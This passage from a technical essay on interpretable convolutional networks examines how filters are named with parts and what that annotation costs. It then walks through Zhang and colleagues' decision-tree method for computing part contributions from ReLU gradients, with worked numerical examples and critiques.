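In *PICNN*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) replace the gates with probabilities and draw a random set of filters for the predicted class at each training step. They report accuracy comparable to or higher than that of the standard networks for nine CNNs and a vision transformer. In both methods, each filter is assigned to a class but may respond to any feature of that class, including several parts at once. Guo and colleagues argue that the class label is still an advantage over the part-based methods, because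 a filter trained to respond to one part has no label, and someone has to work out afterwards which part it responds to.

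## Naming the filters and what the annotation costs

After training, an interpretable filter has a target category but no part name. Zhang and colleagues stress that their method needs no part annotations, which is true of training, since both the network and the decision tree learn from category labels alone. But people still have to name the trained filters before anyone can add up what "the head" contributed, and they have to mark the parts in a set of images before anyone can measure part interpretability or location instability.

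Annotated images stay useful for years, and other researchers can reuse them. Filters have to be named again each time a network is trained, because filter 37 in one training run has no connection with filter 37 in the next.

### The matrix that stores the names

Zhang and colleagues store the names in a matrix A, which has M rows, one for each part, and D columns, one for each filter. An entry is 1 if the filter has that part's name and 0 otherwise. With five filters and two parts, head and feet, it might look like this:

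$$
\mathbf{A}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&1&0\\0&1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

Filters 1, 3 and 4 are head filters, and filters 2 and 5 are feet filters. If the five filters add 2.3, 0.7, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.5 points to the class score, multiplying A by that list gives 3.8 points for the head and 1.2 for the feet.

Each column contains exactly one 1, so every filter gets exactly one name. There is no row for "none of these", so a filter that responds to the joint between head and torso has to be named for one or the other, and a filter that responds to something without a name still gets a part's name. The arithmetic would also work with an extra row for "other", or with 0.6 and 0.4 in the column of a filter that responds to both heads and legs. The explanation would then be less tidy, with some of the score belonging to no named part.

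### Two ways to fill the matrix

Zhang and colleagues manually named every filter in the networks trained on 30 kinds of animal from the ILSVRC 2013 dataset. They looked at the image regions that activated each filter in different photographs and named it after the part those regions covered.

For the other two datasets, which come with marked parts, software assigned the names. It measured how far each filter's active region was from every landmark, across all images of the category, and named the filter after the closest one. The bird dataset, CUB200-2011, has 15 landmarks, but Zhang and colleagues used only the breast, forehead, nape and tail. For the animals in VOC Part, they used the merged parts, such as head and torso.

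The nearest-landmark rule is repeatable and needs no human judgement, but it names every filter, including those that detect no part. A filter that fired at random places on a bird would probably be named a "breast" filter, since the breast is near the middle of the body. None of the four bird landmarks is a foot, so on this dataset the rule could not produce the name "feet filter", which the paper uses in its own example. If the rule measures distance to the centre of each part, it may name a filter for a bird's neck a "head" filter, even though the merged VOC Part annotations count the neck as torso.

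People can notice when a filter makes no sense, but they also tend to find what they expect. Freiesleben (2023) warns in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* of a strong confirmation bias when people interpret synthetic images made to excite one unit of a network. Photographs are less ambiguous, but a labeller with a fixed list of parts and no option to reject a filter is under similar pressure. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether a second person named the same filters, or whether the hand-chosen names would agree with the nearest landmarks. The names and landmarks could be compared on VOC Part, which has both the photographs and the marked parts.

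Even a well-chosen name won't fit a filter in every image. The average filter of the interpretable VGG-16 fired somewhere else, or too weakly to count, in 23% of the VOC Part images that showed the part it matched best.

Later checks are unlikely to catch a wrong name. To test a part's estimated contribution, Zhang and colleagues switch off the filters that A assigns to the part and measure how far the score falls. If ten leg filters are misnamed "head", the estimate and the test both count them as head, so the two can agree perfectly.

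### Does the cost grow with the parts or with the filters?

Naming filters by hand takes O(D) work, where D is the number of filters, because each filter needs its own decision. Zhang and colleagues state that annotation takes O(M) work, where M is the number of parts. That can't be right for naming by hand, since it would mean that a layer of 512 filters takes no longer to name than a layer of 50. D is also far larger than M. The bird networks based on VGG, for example, have 512 filters in the top layer and four part names.

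The experiments also used a separate network for each category to simplify the evaluation. Thirty categories with 512 filters each require up to 15,360 decisions. Zhang and colleagues give no labour times, but at an assumed 30 seconds per decision, the total is 128 hours, or about three working weeks. By using the nearest-landmark rule, they avoided up to 12,544 further decisions for seven categories and four network designs.

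The claim is closer to the truth for the nearest-landmark rule, where people mark M landmarks in each of N images and software does the rest, however many filters there are. The annotation work grows as O(MN), or O(M) if the number of images stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues could use all the images of a category because the landmarks were already marked. Someone without existing marks would probably need far fewer images. The table compares the options for 30 categories, further assuming that 100 images per category are enough and that marking a landmark takes five seconds.

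| Way of naming the filters | Work | Assumed time each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, one network per category | 15,360 filters | 30 s | 128 hours |
| By hand, one network for all 30 categories | 512 filters | 30 s | 4.3 hours |
| Nearest landmark, four landmarks per category | 12,000 landmarks | 5 s | 16.7 hours |

Most of the 128 hours therefore comes from training a separate network for each of the 30 categories. Naming the filters of a single network for all 30 would take much less time, although it would have only about 17 filters per category. Marking landmarks takes longer than naming one such network's filters by hand, but the same marks can be used to name the filters of every later network with no further manual work, so the extra time is recovered by about the fourth network.

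Grouping the filters would also reduce the work. If each group of filters in the compositional networks of Shen and colleagues shares a region that has a name, an annotator could name the whole layer's filters with five decisions in most of the binary tasks.

### The images for checking

Marking the images takes far more labour than naming the filters. CUB200-2011 contains 11,800 photographs with up to 15 landmarks each, or up to 177,000 positions in total. At the assumed five seconds each, marking that many would take about 246 hours for one kind of animal. VOC Part has 107 landmarks for its six animals. The ILSVRC Animal-Part dataset covers 30 kinds of animal but marks only heads and legs. Zhang and colleagues did little of this work themselves, since CUB200-2011 and VOC Part already existed.

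Coarse part annotations also limit what researchers can check. If a dataset has only heads and legs marked, a perfect tail detector has no annotation to match, and researchers can't distinguish an ear filter from a filter for the whole head.

### Naming filters with one reusable dataset

Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, names filters automatically, and the only human work is labelling one dataset. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes the method more fully. The dataset, Broden, merges five existing collections of labelled images, mostly labelled pixel by pixel. It has 1,197 classes, of which 234 are parts, and an average part class has 854 example images. That makes about 200,000 part examples, which can be reused for new networks without relabelling.

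The first steps are the same as for part interpretability, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from this method: run every image through the network and mark the regions behind the strongest 0.5% of a filter's activations. Network Dissection then compares the marked pixels with the labelled pixels of every concept in Broden, and gives the filter the name of the concept with the highest overlap, provided that it exceeds 0.04. The overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), is a single figure for the whole dataset and not one for each image:

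$$
\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}}|M_k(\mathbf{x})\cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}}|M_k(\mathbf{x})\cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}
$$

Here M is the region that filter k marks in image **x**, and L is the region labelled as concept c. For parts, the sums include only images with at least one labelled part.

To test the names, Zhou and colleagues showed raters fifteen images with the filter's active patches highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In the top convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters accepted the automatic name in 71% of votes, compared with 91% for human-written descriptions. In the lowest layer, they accepted the automatic name in 37% of votes. Some disagreements were as much about wording as substance. For example, Network Dissection named one filter "crosswalk", while a person described it as "horizontal lines".

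Raters had accepted a description for 194 filters in the top layer. Of these, only 16 were part detectors, while 114 were object detectors. The network had learned to recognise scenes, which probably favours whole objects. For the 16 part detectors, 75% of the votes accepted the automatic names.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the vocabulary limits which filters can be named. A filter that detects something missing from Broden scores badly, however consistent it is. Broden also ignores position, so the pixels of a "left front cat leg" are labeled only "cat" and "leg". A filter trained with the filter loss may respond to the left eye and not the right, but Broden has no label for that distinction. For a new field, someone has to build a new dataset first, and only pathologists or radiologists can draw the outlines on medical images.

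Freiesleben is much more critical of the method. He points out that even the best examples reach an overlap of only about 30%, and that Bau and colleagues do not justify the threshold of 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. He adds that even in ResNet, the most interpretable network by this measure, only a small fraction of the filters pass the threshold, and they cover about a quarter of the concepts.

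The low overlaps result partly from the procedure, which always marks 0.5% of all pixels, whatever the filter detects. If heads cover 2% of all pixels, a filter that fires only on heads can reach an overlap of at most 0.5/2, or 25%. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, the limit is 10%. An overlap of 30% may therefore belong to a very good detector. Zhou and colleagues also defend the threshold by noting that changing it alters how many filters pass but not how the networks rank. That is a fair defence for comparing networks, but it gives no reason to trust the name of a particular filter with an overlap of 5%.

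More fundamentally, Freiesleben objects that a matching name doesn't show how the network uses the filter. He argues that a filter represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing the filter also removes the concept's role in the prediction. In the follow-up experiments he cites, removing filters reduced accuracy on a class by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. Up to 37 filters in ResNet match "airplane", and he expects removing all of them to make only a minor difference.

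That last step is doubtful. If 37 filters all detect airplanes, removing one should have little effect, because the other 36 still detect them. Removing all 37 could have a much larger effect, but Freiesleben cites no experiment that did this.

This objection also applies less to the decision-tree method than to Network Dissection, because the method does not infer a filter's importance from its name. Labeling a filter "head" in A means only that it fires at the head. The method calculates how much the filter adds to the score separately, using the fully connected layers. But Freiesleben's requirement still applies to a statement that combines the two, such as "The head contributed 10%." That statement is wrong if the filters were responding to something next to the head, and no calculation on the fully connected layers can reveal the error.

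### Growing part graphs from a few examples

Before the interpretable filters, Quanshi Zhang and his co-workers tried a different way to reduce annotation, which was to leave the network unchanged and look for useful activations inside its mixed filters. The work began with *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning* (2016), and Zhang, Cao and colleagues continued it in *Mining Object Parts from CNNs via Active Question-Answering* (2017).

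The result is an And-Or graph, a tree in which an OR node offers alternatives and an AND node combines several components. The graph for a part has four layers:

- The part itself, such as a head, is an OR node that chooses between templates.
- A template is an AND node for one appearance of the part, such as a head seen from the side. It combines several smaller patterns.
- Each pattern is an OR node tied to one area of one filter's feature map. It picks a single unit from that area, which lets the pattern shift a little when the animal moves.
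- The units of the feature maps are at the bottom.

The graph labels areas within feature maps, so it doesn't need to label whole filters. If a filter fires on both heads and legs, its upper activations can belong to the head graph and its lower ones to the leg graph. Each pattern also predicts the part's position from its own position and a learned offset. The 2016 method penalises a template when its position differs from these predictions, but the penalty stops growing at a distance of 37 pixels, so one badly misplaced pattern can't outweigh all the others.

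Active question-answering is a way to choose which images a person should annotate. The program uses the current graph to locate the part in all unannotated images and picks out the ones that the graph fits badly. It then estimates how much an answer about each of these would improve the graph, and shows the most useful images to a person. The person draws a box around the part and states whether it matches an existing template. The program uses the answer to refine that template or start a new one. Zhang and colleagues used between a sixth and a third as many part annotations as Fast R-CNN, a standard object detector, and located parts with similar or better accuracy. *Mining Interpretable AOG Representations from Convolutional Networks via Active Question Answering* (2018), a later version, uses between 3 and 20 annotated parts to guide the learning.

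The survey by Zhang and Zhu describes two related methods that also start from about three annotated examples of a part. In one, people look at the patterns the program has found and delete those unrelated to the part. The other separates the mixed patterns in every filter without annotation, then uses the examples to select the patterns for the part. This second method's errors in locating parts were about a third lower than those of the next best method.

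With three examples per part, the amount of annotation does scale as O(M). For 30 categories with four parts each, people would draw 360 boxes. But these methods address an easier problem than the decision tree does. They are tested on how well a graph finds the head in a new photograph, and a graph can do this using activations that have little influence on the class score.

The graphs could still help to fill in A with less annotation. They could predict landmarks where no one has marked them, and the nearest-landmark rule could then name the filters. Zhang and colleagues used marked landmarks or hand-chosen names in the decision-tree experiments, so the accuracy of this combination is unknown.

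### Text labels without a human labeller

More recent programs describe a filter, usually called a "neuron" in this work, in words without a pixel-labelled dataset or a person. MILAN passes the image regions that activate the filter to a model that writes captions. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match, to find the word that best fits the images that activate the filter most. INVERT chooses the dataset label whose images the filter separates best from the rest.

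Describing each filter this way costs very little, but people do very little checking of the descriptions. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests such descriptions automatically. A text-to-image model generates pictures from a description, the network processes them along with a control set of ordinary photographs, and the test compares how strongly the filter responds to each set.

Kopf and colleagues' main score, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the filter more than a randomly chosen control photograph. A perfect description would score 1 and a useless one 0.5. They first tried the test on units in the output layer, whose meanings are known because each stands for one class. The correct class names scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, and random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so the test can separate good descriptions from bad ones.

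They then tested descriptions of 50 units from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. Depending on the network, the average AUC was between 0.78 and 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and between 0.73 and 0.96 for INVERT, which has an advantage because it chooses labels by the same measure. MILAN averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, which is close to guessing. It often produced phrases such as "white areas" or "nothing", which a text-to-image model can hardly draw. In ResNet-18, all the methods did worse in lower layers.

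A high CoSy score would not be enough to justify entering a name in matrix A. CoSy averages the filter's activation over the whole feature map, so the score doesn't depend on where the filter fires. Suppose a filter detects dogs' ears. Nearly all generated pictures of "dog" would contain ears and activate it, while most control photographs would contain no dog. The label "dog" would therefore score almost as well as "dog's ear", and "dog's nose" might too if the pictures showed the whole face. The test also barely penalises labels that are too narrow, so "Dalmatian" would score well for a filter that responds to every breed.

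A version for parts could use other parts of the same animal as the control, to test whether close-ups of ears activate the filter more than close-ups of noses or tails. Kopf and colleagues found that prompts for close-ups work well with networks trained on objects, so this seems feasible. But text-to-image models can't depict everything, and they may fail on an unusual part or a rare kind of tissue. A part-level version would still not test Freiesleben's second requirement, because it measures when a filter fires and not what the network does with the result.

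### Learning a shared set of parts

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the annotation needed. It learns a new vocabulary of parts from a large vision model, DINOv2, and makes the classifier work from those parts, instead of naming the filters of a classifier. It leaves DINOv2 unchanged.

DisParQ learns 1,024 reference vectors, called concepts, which all the categories in a dataset share. For a new image, it compares the features at every position with all the concepts and selects the 16 that match best overall. It then assigns each position to exactly one of the 16. A further code records how the concept looks in this image, such as the kind of wheel. A small network is trained to reconstruct DINOv2's summary of the whole image from these codes and their positions alone. Training uses no category labels, part annotations or text.

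The compression reduces accuracy very little. A simple classifier using the reconstructed summary correctly classified 83.2% of ImageNet images, compared with 83.4% using DINOv2's original summary.

Pardyl and colleagues checked the parts on PartImageNet, a dataset with outlines for 40 classes of part, and on CUB200-2011, a bird dataset with 15 finer landmarks. In one test, they took a marked part in one image and searched the other images for the region with the most similar concepts. On PartImageNet, the top result showed the same part 79.7% of the time, barely more than the 79.2% for the best earlier method without labels. On CUB200-2011, the rate was only 36.8%, against 30.9%. The method is much better at matching large parts across images than at distinguishing fine ones, such as a bird's nape and crown.

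They also asked 120 people to look at examples of a concept and pick the matching region in a new image from four options. People chose correctly 69% of the time, compared with 60% for PIP-Net, an earlier method based on learned prototypes, and 53% for CFM, which takes its concept names from a text vocabulary. Guessing would give 25%. Having ready-made names therefore did not make CFM's concepts easier to recognise. Its concepts also covered the same part less consistently on PartImageNet (12.4% against 16.3%), though both scores are low.

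DisParQ reduces the work of naming but doesn't eliminate it, because its concepts are only numbers until someone looks at them. At the assumed 30 seconds each, naming 1,024 concepts takes about 8.5 hours, and the names then apply to every category in the dataset. Pardyl and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset, so a new dataset would need its own round of naming.

It also allows a more direct answer to the objection about function. The classifier receives only the concepts, their positions and their appearance codes, so removing a concept and rerunning the classifier on the rest shows how much the prediction depended on it. In the examples that Pardyl and colleagues present, the four largest contributions made up between 56% and 100% of the total drop in the class score. They caution that recognisable concepts do not establish that a prediction is "causally grounded", since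 a concept that looks like a clean part may still encode a spurious correlation from the training data. These results apply only to a classifier built on DisParQ and provide no names for the filters of an already trained CNN.

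## Computing part contributions and building the decision tree

Once every filter has a name, a statement like "the head contributed 60%" still requires calculating the percentage. The filters' activations pass through the fully connected layers before they become a score, and in the standard VGG-16 those layers contain 8,192 hidden units. Zhang and colleagues calculate the percentage using the fact that, in a ReLU network, these layers together compute a weighted sum of the activations for any single image.

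### A weighted sum for each image

A ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so for a given image each hidden unit is either on or off. Once the on/off pattern is fixed, only multiplications and additions remain.

Consider a tiny network that receives the activation of a head filter, x₁, and of a feet filter, x₂. It has two hidden units and one score:

$$
h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\qquad y=2h_1+5h_2+1
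$$

In a photograph dominated by the head, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, only h₁ is on, and the score is 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 1 = 9. In a photograph dominated by the feet, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, h₁ and h₂ are both on, and the score is −3x₁ + 7x₂ + 1 = 19. The network is the same in both cases, but each unit of head activation adds 2 to the score in the head photograph and subtracts 3 in the feet photograph.

*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) treats such a weight as a sum over paths, counting a path only if every unit along it is active. In the feet photograph, the head activation reaches the score through h₁, which contributes 1 × 2, and through h₂, which contributes −1 × 5, so the weight is −3. In the head photograph, h₂ is off, so the weight is 2.

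Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, derive the general formula. For each hidden layer they define a matrix D that has a 1 on its diagonal for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. With three fully connected layers, as in VGG-16, the score is

$$
y=W_3D_2\big(W_2D_1(W_1x+b_1)+b_2\big)+b_3=g^{\top}x+b,\qquad g^{\top}=W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1
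$$

where the W's are the layers' weights and b collects all the terms that don't involve x. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, had already proved this for a wider family of networks. They point out that the formula is exact, unlike a simple model fitted to imitate the network, and that two images with the same on/off pattern get exactly the same weights.

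The weights g are the gradient of the score y with respect to the activations x. Standard software computes this gradient in one backward pass, so there is no need to multiply the matrices explicitly. The remaining term b equals y − gᵀx. Zhang and colleagues call g the rationale of the prediction.

Each on/off pattern has its own rationale. An example network in the paper by Sudjianto and colleagues has only two inputs and six hidden units, yet it divides the input plane into 22 regions with different patterns. With 8,192 hidden units, nearly every photograph will have its own pattern, so a thousand photographs of birds would have about a thousand rationales. That is too many to read, so the tree summarises them.

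The formula exactly breaks down the score the network gave an image, but it doesn't predict what the score would be if a part were missing. In the head photograph, the head contributes 2 × 3 = 6 of the 9 points. If the head activation dropped to zero, however, h₂ would switch on and the score would fall by only 1 point, to 2 + 5 + 1 = 8.

### The contribution of a filter and of a part

In a real network, g contains a separate weight for every position in every feature map. For VGG-16 that makes 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 weights per image. Zhang and colleagues pool them into one activation and one weight for each filter d:

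$$
\mathbf{x}^{(d)}=\frac{1}{s_d}\sum_{p}x_p^{(d)},\qquad \mathbf{g}^{(d)}=\frac{s_d}{L^2}\sum_{p}g_p^{(d)},\qquad y\approx\mathbf{g}^{\top}\mathbf{x}+b
$$

The sums run over the positions p in the filter's feature map. L is the width of the map (14 in VGG-16), and s_d is the filter's mean activation over all images and positions. The pooled activation is the filter's total activation divided by s_d. The pooled weight is the average of the filter's 196 weights, multiplied by s_d to compensate.

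The factor s_d cancels when a filter's weight and activation are multiplied, so it doesn't affect contributions. It does matter when comparing the rationales of different images. A filter with activations around 1,000 can have a large effect even with tiny weights, so without the rescaling it would hardly count in the comparison.

Pooling turns the exact formula into an approximation because the fully connected layers have different weights for different positions. Zhang and colleagues justify pooling by noting that an interpretable filter has a single peak, but a single peak doesn't remove the error. Suppose a 2×2 map has an activation of 8 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the weights are 0.5 in that corner and 0.1 in the other three positions. The filter adds 0.5 × 8 = 4 points. The average weight is 0.2, so the pooled contribution is 1.6, and the missing 2.4 points end up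 in b, which isn't credited to any part. Averaging the weights in proportion to the activations would give the correct 4 with little extra computation. The published version is accurate only if the weights are similar across positions, so that a head in the corner counts about as much as a head in the middle.

A filter's contribution is its pooled weight times its pooled activation. A part's contribution is the sum of its filters' contributions. The matrix A of filter names determines which filters belong to each part. The table shows the calculation for photograph A, of a standing bird, in a network with one filter per part, where the pooled weights are **g** = (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) and the pooled activations are **x** = (1.0, 0.2, 0.5).

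| Filter | Weight | Activation | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 71% |
| Wing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Feet | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 27% |

The three contributions add up to 1.12 points, and the shares are percentages of that total.

Contributions can be negative. To draw pie charts, Zhang and colleagues divide the absolute value of each part's contribution by the sum of all the absolute values. In the feet photograph from the tiny network, the head contributed −3 points and the feet 21, so the head would get 3/24, or 12.5%, of the pie even though it lowered the score. The chart therefore doesn't show whether a part raised or lowered the score, or how much of the score comes from the constant b, which belongs to no part.

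The shares also refer to one category's score, before the softmax compares categories. If a network distinguishes several animals, a head that raises the score for "bird" may also raise the score for "chicken", so the shares for "bird" alone don't explain why the network scored one category higher than the other. Zhang and colleagues build a separate tree for each category.

### Comparing the rationales of different images

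A second standing bird, B, has **g** = (0.7, 0.1, 0.7), and a flying bird, C, has **g** = (0.5, 0.86, 0.1). The network gives most weight to the head and feet for B, as it does for A, and to the wings for C.

The cosine measures how similar these weights are. It is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions and 0 if the vectors are at right angles. The cosine is 0.99 for A and B, 0.54 for A and C, and 0.51 for B and C.

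The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. Zhang and colleagues also rescale every rationale to length 1, dividing it, the score and b by the rationale's original length. The three birds' vectors already have lengths within 1% of 1. Rescaling leaves the shares for one image unchanged, but it can change how two images rank. For example, an image with a score of 10 and a rationale of length 2 ranks above one with a score of 8 and a rationale of length 1, but after rescaling their scores are 5 and 8.

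Zhang and colleagues describe a rationale as the set of parts that are active and contribute to the prediction, but the vector they compare, **g**, contains only weights, not activations. Two images with the same rationale can therefore have very different explanations in terms of parts. For example, a bird with the same weights as A but with its head mostly hidden might have **x** = (0.1, 0.2, 1.0). The cosine similarity between its rationale and A's is exactly 1, yet its feet contribute 86% of the total and its head 11%.

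### What a node holds

Each node of the tree represents a group of images and holds one linear formula that is meant to fit all of them. This formula is a decision mode:

$$
h_v(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}+b,\qquad \mathbf{w}=\boldsymbol{\alpha}\circ\bar{\mathbf{g}}
$$

The circle means multiplying matching entries. The vector **ḡ** is the group's shared direction, and **α** is a list of zeros and ones that selects which filters the mode uses.

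The shared direction is the unit vector with the highest total cosine similarity to the rationales in the group. Scaling each rationale to length 1, adding them, and rescaling the sum to length 1 gives this vector. For A and B, it is **ḡ** = (0.75, 0.10, 0.65).

Zhang and colleagues then choose **α** and b to minimise

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_i+b-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\boldsymbol{\alpha}\rVert_1
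$$

where the sum runs over the n images in the group. The squared term penalises errors in the predicted scores, and the other term charges a small fee, λ, for every filter the mode keeps. In the example, the wing filter adds 0.02 points to A's score. If it also adds 0.02 to B's, the mode can drop it, set **α** = (1, 0, 1), and raise b by 0.02 without any loss of accuracy. The mode's weights are then **w** = (0.75, 0, 0.65).

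The fit favours filters whose contributions vary between images, although the intent is to leave out filters that hardly matter. If a head filter contributed exactly 0.8 points to every image in a group, the mode could drop that filter and raise b by 0.8 with no loss. A filter with a large but steady contribution may therefore be dropped, and so may one that is active in only a few images.

This may be rare in practice because the penalty per filter is low. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 10⁻⁶ times the square root of n, which comes to 0.00001 per filter for a group of 100 images. They don't report how many filters the modes keep, or how they search the 2⁵¹² possible selections in a layer of 512 filters.

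### How the tree grows

The tree starts with one leaf for every positive image, meaning every training image of the category that the tree explains. A leaf keeps all the filters and uses the image's own rationale as its weights, so it reproduces the image's score exactly. All the leaves hang directly from the root. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. For each pair of nodes directly below the root, estimate how much merging them would improve an objective, E.
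2. Merge the pair with the largest improvement in log E per image. The new node hangs from the root, and the two old nodes become its children.
3. Fit **ḡ**, **α** and b for the new node's images.
4. Stop when no merge would increase log E.

The objective weighs how well the tree separates the category from other images against the number of modes. Its logarithm is

$$
\log E=\sum_{i\in\Omega^+}\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}-\beta\lvert V\rvert,\qquad P_i=\frac{\exp(\gamma\hat h_i)}{\sum_{j\in\Omega}\exp(\gamma\hat h_j)}
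$$

Ω⁺ contains the positive images, and Ω contains all training images, including those of other things. |V| is the number of nodes directly below the root, and ĥᵢ is the score image i gets from the one of these nodes that suits it best. P is high for the birds if the tree scores them higher than the other images. Q is the same quantity for the starting tree, so it never changes. Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 and γ to 1 divided by the average score of the positive images.

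Each merge removes one node from below the root, which adds 1 to log E, but it may also make the tree worse at telling birds from other things. Suppose merging A and B would reduce the sum of the log P values by 0.1, and merging A and C would reduce it by 0.6. The net gains are 0.9 and 0.4, or 0.45 and 0.2 per image, so A and B merge. If adding C to their group would then reduce the sum by 1.3, log E would fall by 0.3, so the algorithm would stop, leaving one mode for the standing birds and one for the flying bird.

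The choice of which nodes to merge depends only on the gain in log E, not on cosine similarity, which is used to define the shared direction **ḡ** and later to guide new images down the tree. Merging images with similar rationales will often lose little discrimination because one formula fits them both, but two quite different rationales can also merge if the loss is small.

Sudjianto and colleagues have a similar problem with ReLU networks for tabular data such as credit records, where many of the linear formulas each apply to only one training example. They do compare the formulas directly and merge neighbouring regions whose formulas have similar coefficients.

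The objective also penalises errors in individual birds' scores surprisingly little. For any selection of filters, the best b makes the errors in a group average zero, so a merge leaves the total of the group's predicted scores unchanged, provided each image still gets its score from its own group. The sum of log P over the birds can then change only through the denominator of P, which shrinks if other images get lower scores or if the birds' own scores become more equal. A merge that gave every bird in a group the same average score could therefore raise log E, even though it erased all the differences between the network's scores for those birds. Only the squared error in the fit for **α** and b penalises that loss.

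### The shape of the finished tree

Dividing the gain by the number of images favours merges between small groups. If merging two groups of 50 images gains 0.9, the score is 0.009 per image, compared with 0.45 for A and B. This should produce a fairly balanced tree, in which small groups combine into medium ones and medium ones into large ones. The division appears in the paper's text but not in its pseudocode.

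The published trees are unbalanced. For VGG-16 and the CUB200-2011 birds, Zhang and colleagues report 5 nodes in the second layer, directly below the root, 32 in the fifth, 64 in the tenth, 230 in the fiftieth and 430 in the hundredth. Nodes split in two from the second layer down, so a balanced tree with the same 5 nodes in its second layer would have 1,280 in its tenth, and 14 layers would be enough for all 11,800 photographs.

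Between the fiftieth and the hundredth layer, the node count grows by only 4 per layer. This roughly matches the growth expected if each main branch were a long chain that split off one image at a time, and if the count still included leaves that ended higher up. If so, most of the lower layers separate individual images from a large group and don't divide birds into recognisable types.

The second layer is easier to use, with an average of 4.8 nodes across the 30 animal categories of the ILSVRC dataset and 3.8 across the six in VOC Part. Zhang and colleagues also say they are mainly interested in the general modes near the top of the tree.

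### Explaining a new image

To explain a new prediction, the program first runs the network and computes the image's rationale. Starting at the root, it repeatedly moves to the child whose weights **w** have the highest cosine similarity to that rationale, until it reaches a leaf. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting path a parse tree. Each node on the path gives an explanation at a different level of detail, computed by combining the node's weights with the new image's activations.

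Suppose the tree has the mode for A and B, with weights (0.75, 0, 0.65), and the leaf for C. A new bird, D, has **g** = (0.72, 0.2, 0.66) and **x** = (0.9, 0.3, 0.6). Its rationale has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the mode for A and B and 0.60 with C, so D's path goes to the standing birds, A and B, and then to B, which matches D slightly better than A.

| Source of the weights | Head | Wing | Feet |
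|---|---|---|---|
| Mode for A and B | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| D's own rationale | 59% | 5% | 36% |

The mode gives a simpler explanation that omits the wings. D's own rationale, shown in the table, is more accurate, and the program had to compute it before it could find D's path through the tree. The leaf further down holds the rationale of B, a different bird, so it doesn't recover D's either. For a single image, then, the tree adds no numerical information about the parts, but it does show that D belongs to a group of, say, 400 birds that the network treats in much the same way.

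### Why this is not an ordinary decision tree

In an ordinary decision tree, each node tests a condition on the input, such as whether the wing activation is above 0.5, and each leaf holds a result, such as "flying bird". Wan and colleagues describe tree-based explanations in vision this way, with branches as decision criteria and leaves as outcomes.

*ConceptTree* (2026), a recent example, represents a robot's situation as a list of concepts and uses a decision tree to choose its next skill from them. Each node tests a single concept, so the conditions along the path explain the choice. A user can change one concept and run the tree again to see which skill the robot would have chosen in a different situation.

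Each node in Zhang and colleagues' decision tree holds a linear explanation shared by a group of images, rather than a question. An image moves down the tree according to its gradient, which has to come from the network, so a person with only the photograph and the tree couldn't follow the path. The prediction also comes from the network, which has already classified the image. The formulas in the tree's second layer produce scores too, and these can be used to test how much information the tree loses.

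The method is a form of hierarchical clustering, a comparison Zhang and colleagues also make. A single linear classifier has one set of weights for every image, which is easy to interpret but too crude for a deep network, which has a different set for nearly every image. The second layer of the tree is a compromise, with about four or five sets.

### Trees that imitate the network's outputs

Another way to get a tree from a network is distillation, which trains a simpler model to reproduce the network's predictions. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, do this with a tree whose nodes each contain a filter as large as the input. A node multiplies its filter with the input and converts the result into a probability of going right or left. Each leaf stores a fixed set of class probabilities. The explanation for a prediction is the series of filters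 on the path to the most probable leaf.

On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% accuracy when it learned from the true labels alone and 96.76% when it also learned from a CNN's predictions. The CNN itself reached 99.21%. Distillation also raised accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60% in predicting the outcomes of Connect Four games, and from 78.0% to 81.0% in recognising letters from numerical measurements. The teacher networks for the letters were 95.9% accurate, so most of the gap between the tree and its teachers remained.

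Chu and colleagues object that a simpler model can't be relied on to imitate a deep network, so an explanation of the simpler model may be wrong about the network. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that their tree reflects the network "more directly and strictly" because it uses the network's gradients. That is true of the leaves, but the general modes in the second layer are approximations too. The objection also doesn't apply to Frosst and Hinton's tree when it replaces the network, as they intended, because the tree is then explaining its own decisions. However, their tree makes about four times as many errors on MNIST as the network.

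Distillation can use a network's internal features as well as its outputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that extracts a decision tree in polynomial time, so its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The algorithm relies on the assumption that the network's internal representation encodes the tree's intermediate steps linearly. Learning the same tree from examples or from the network's answers alone is much harder.

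### A tree of images and critical filters

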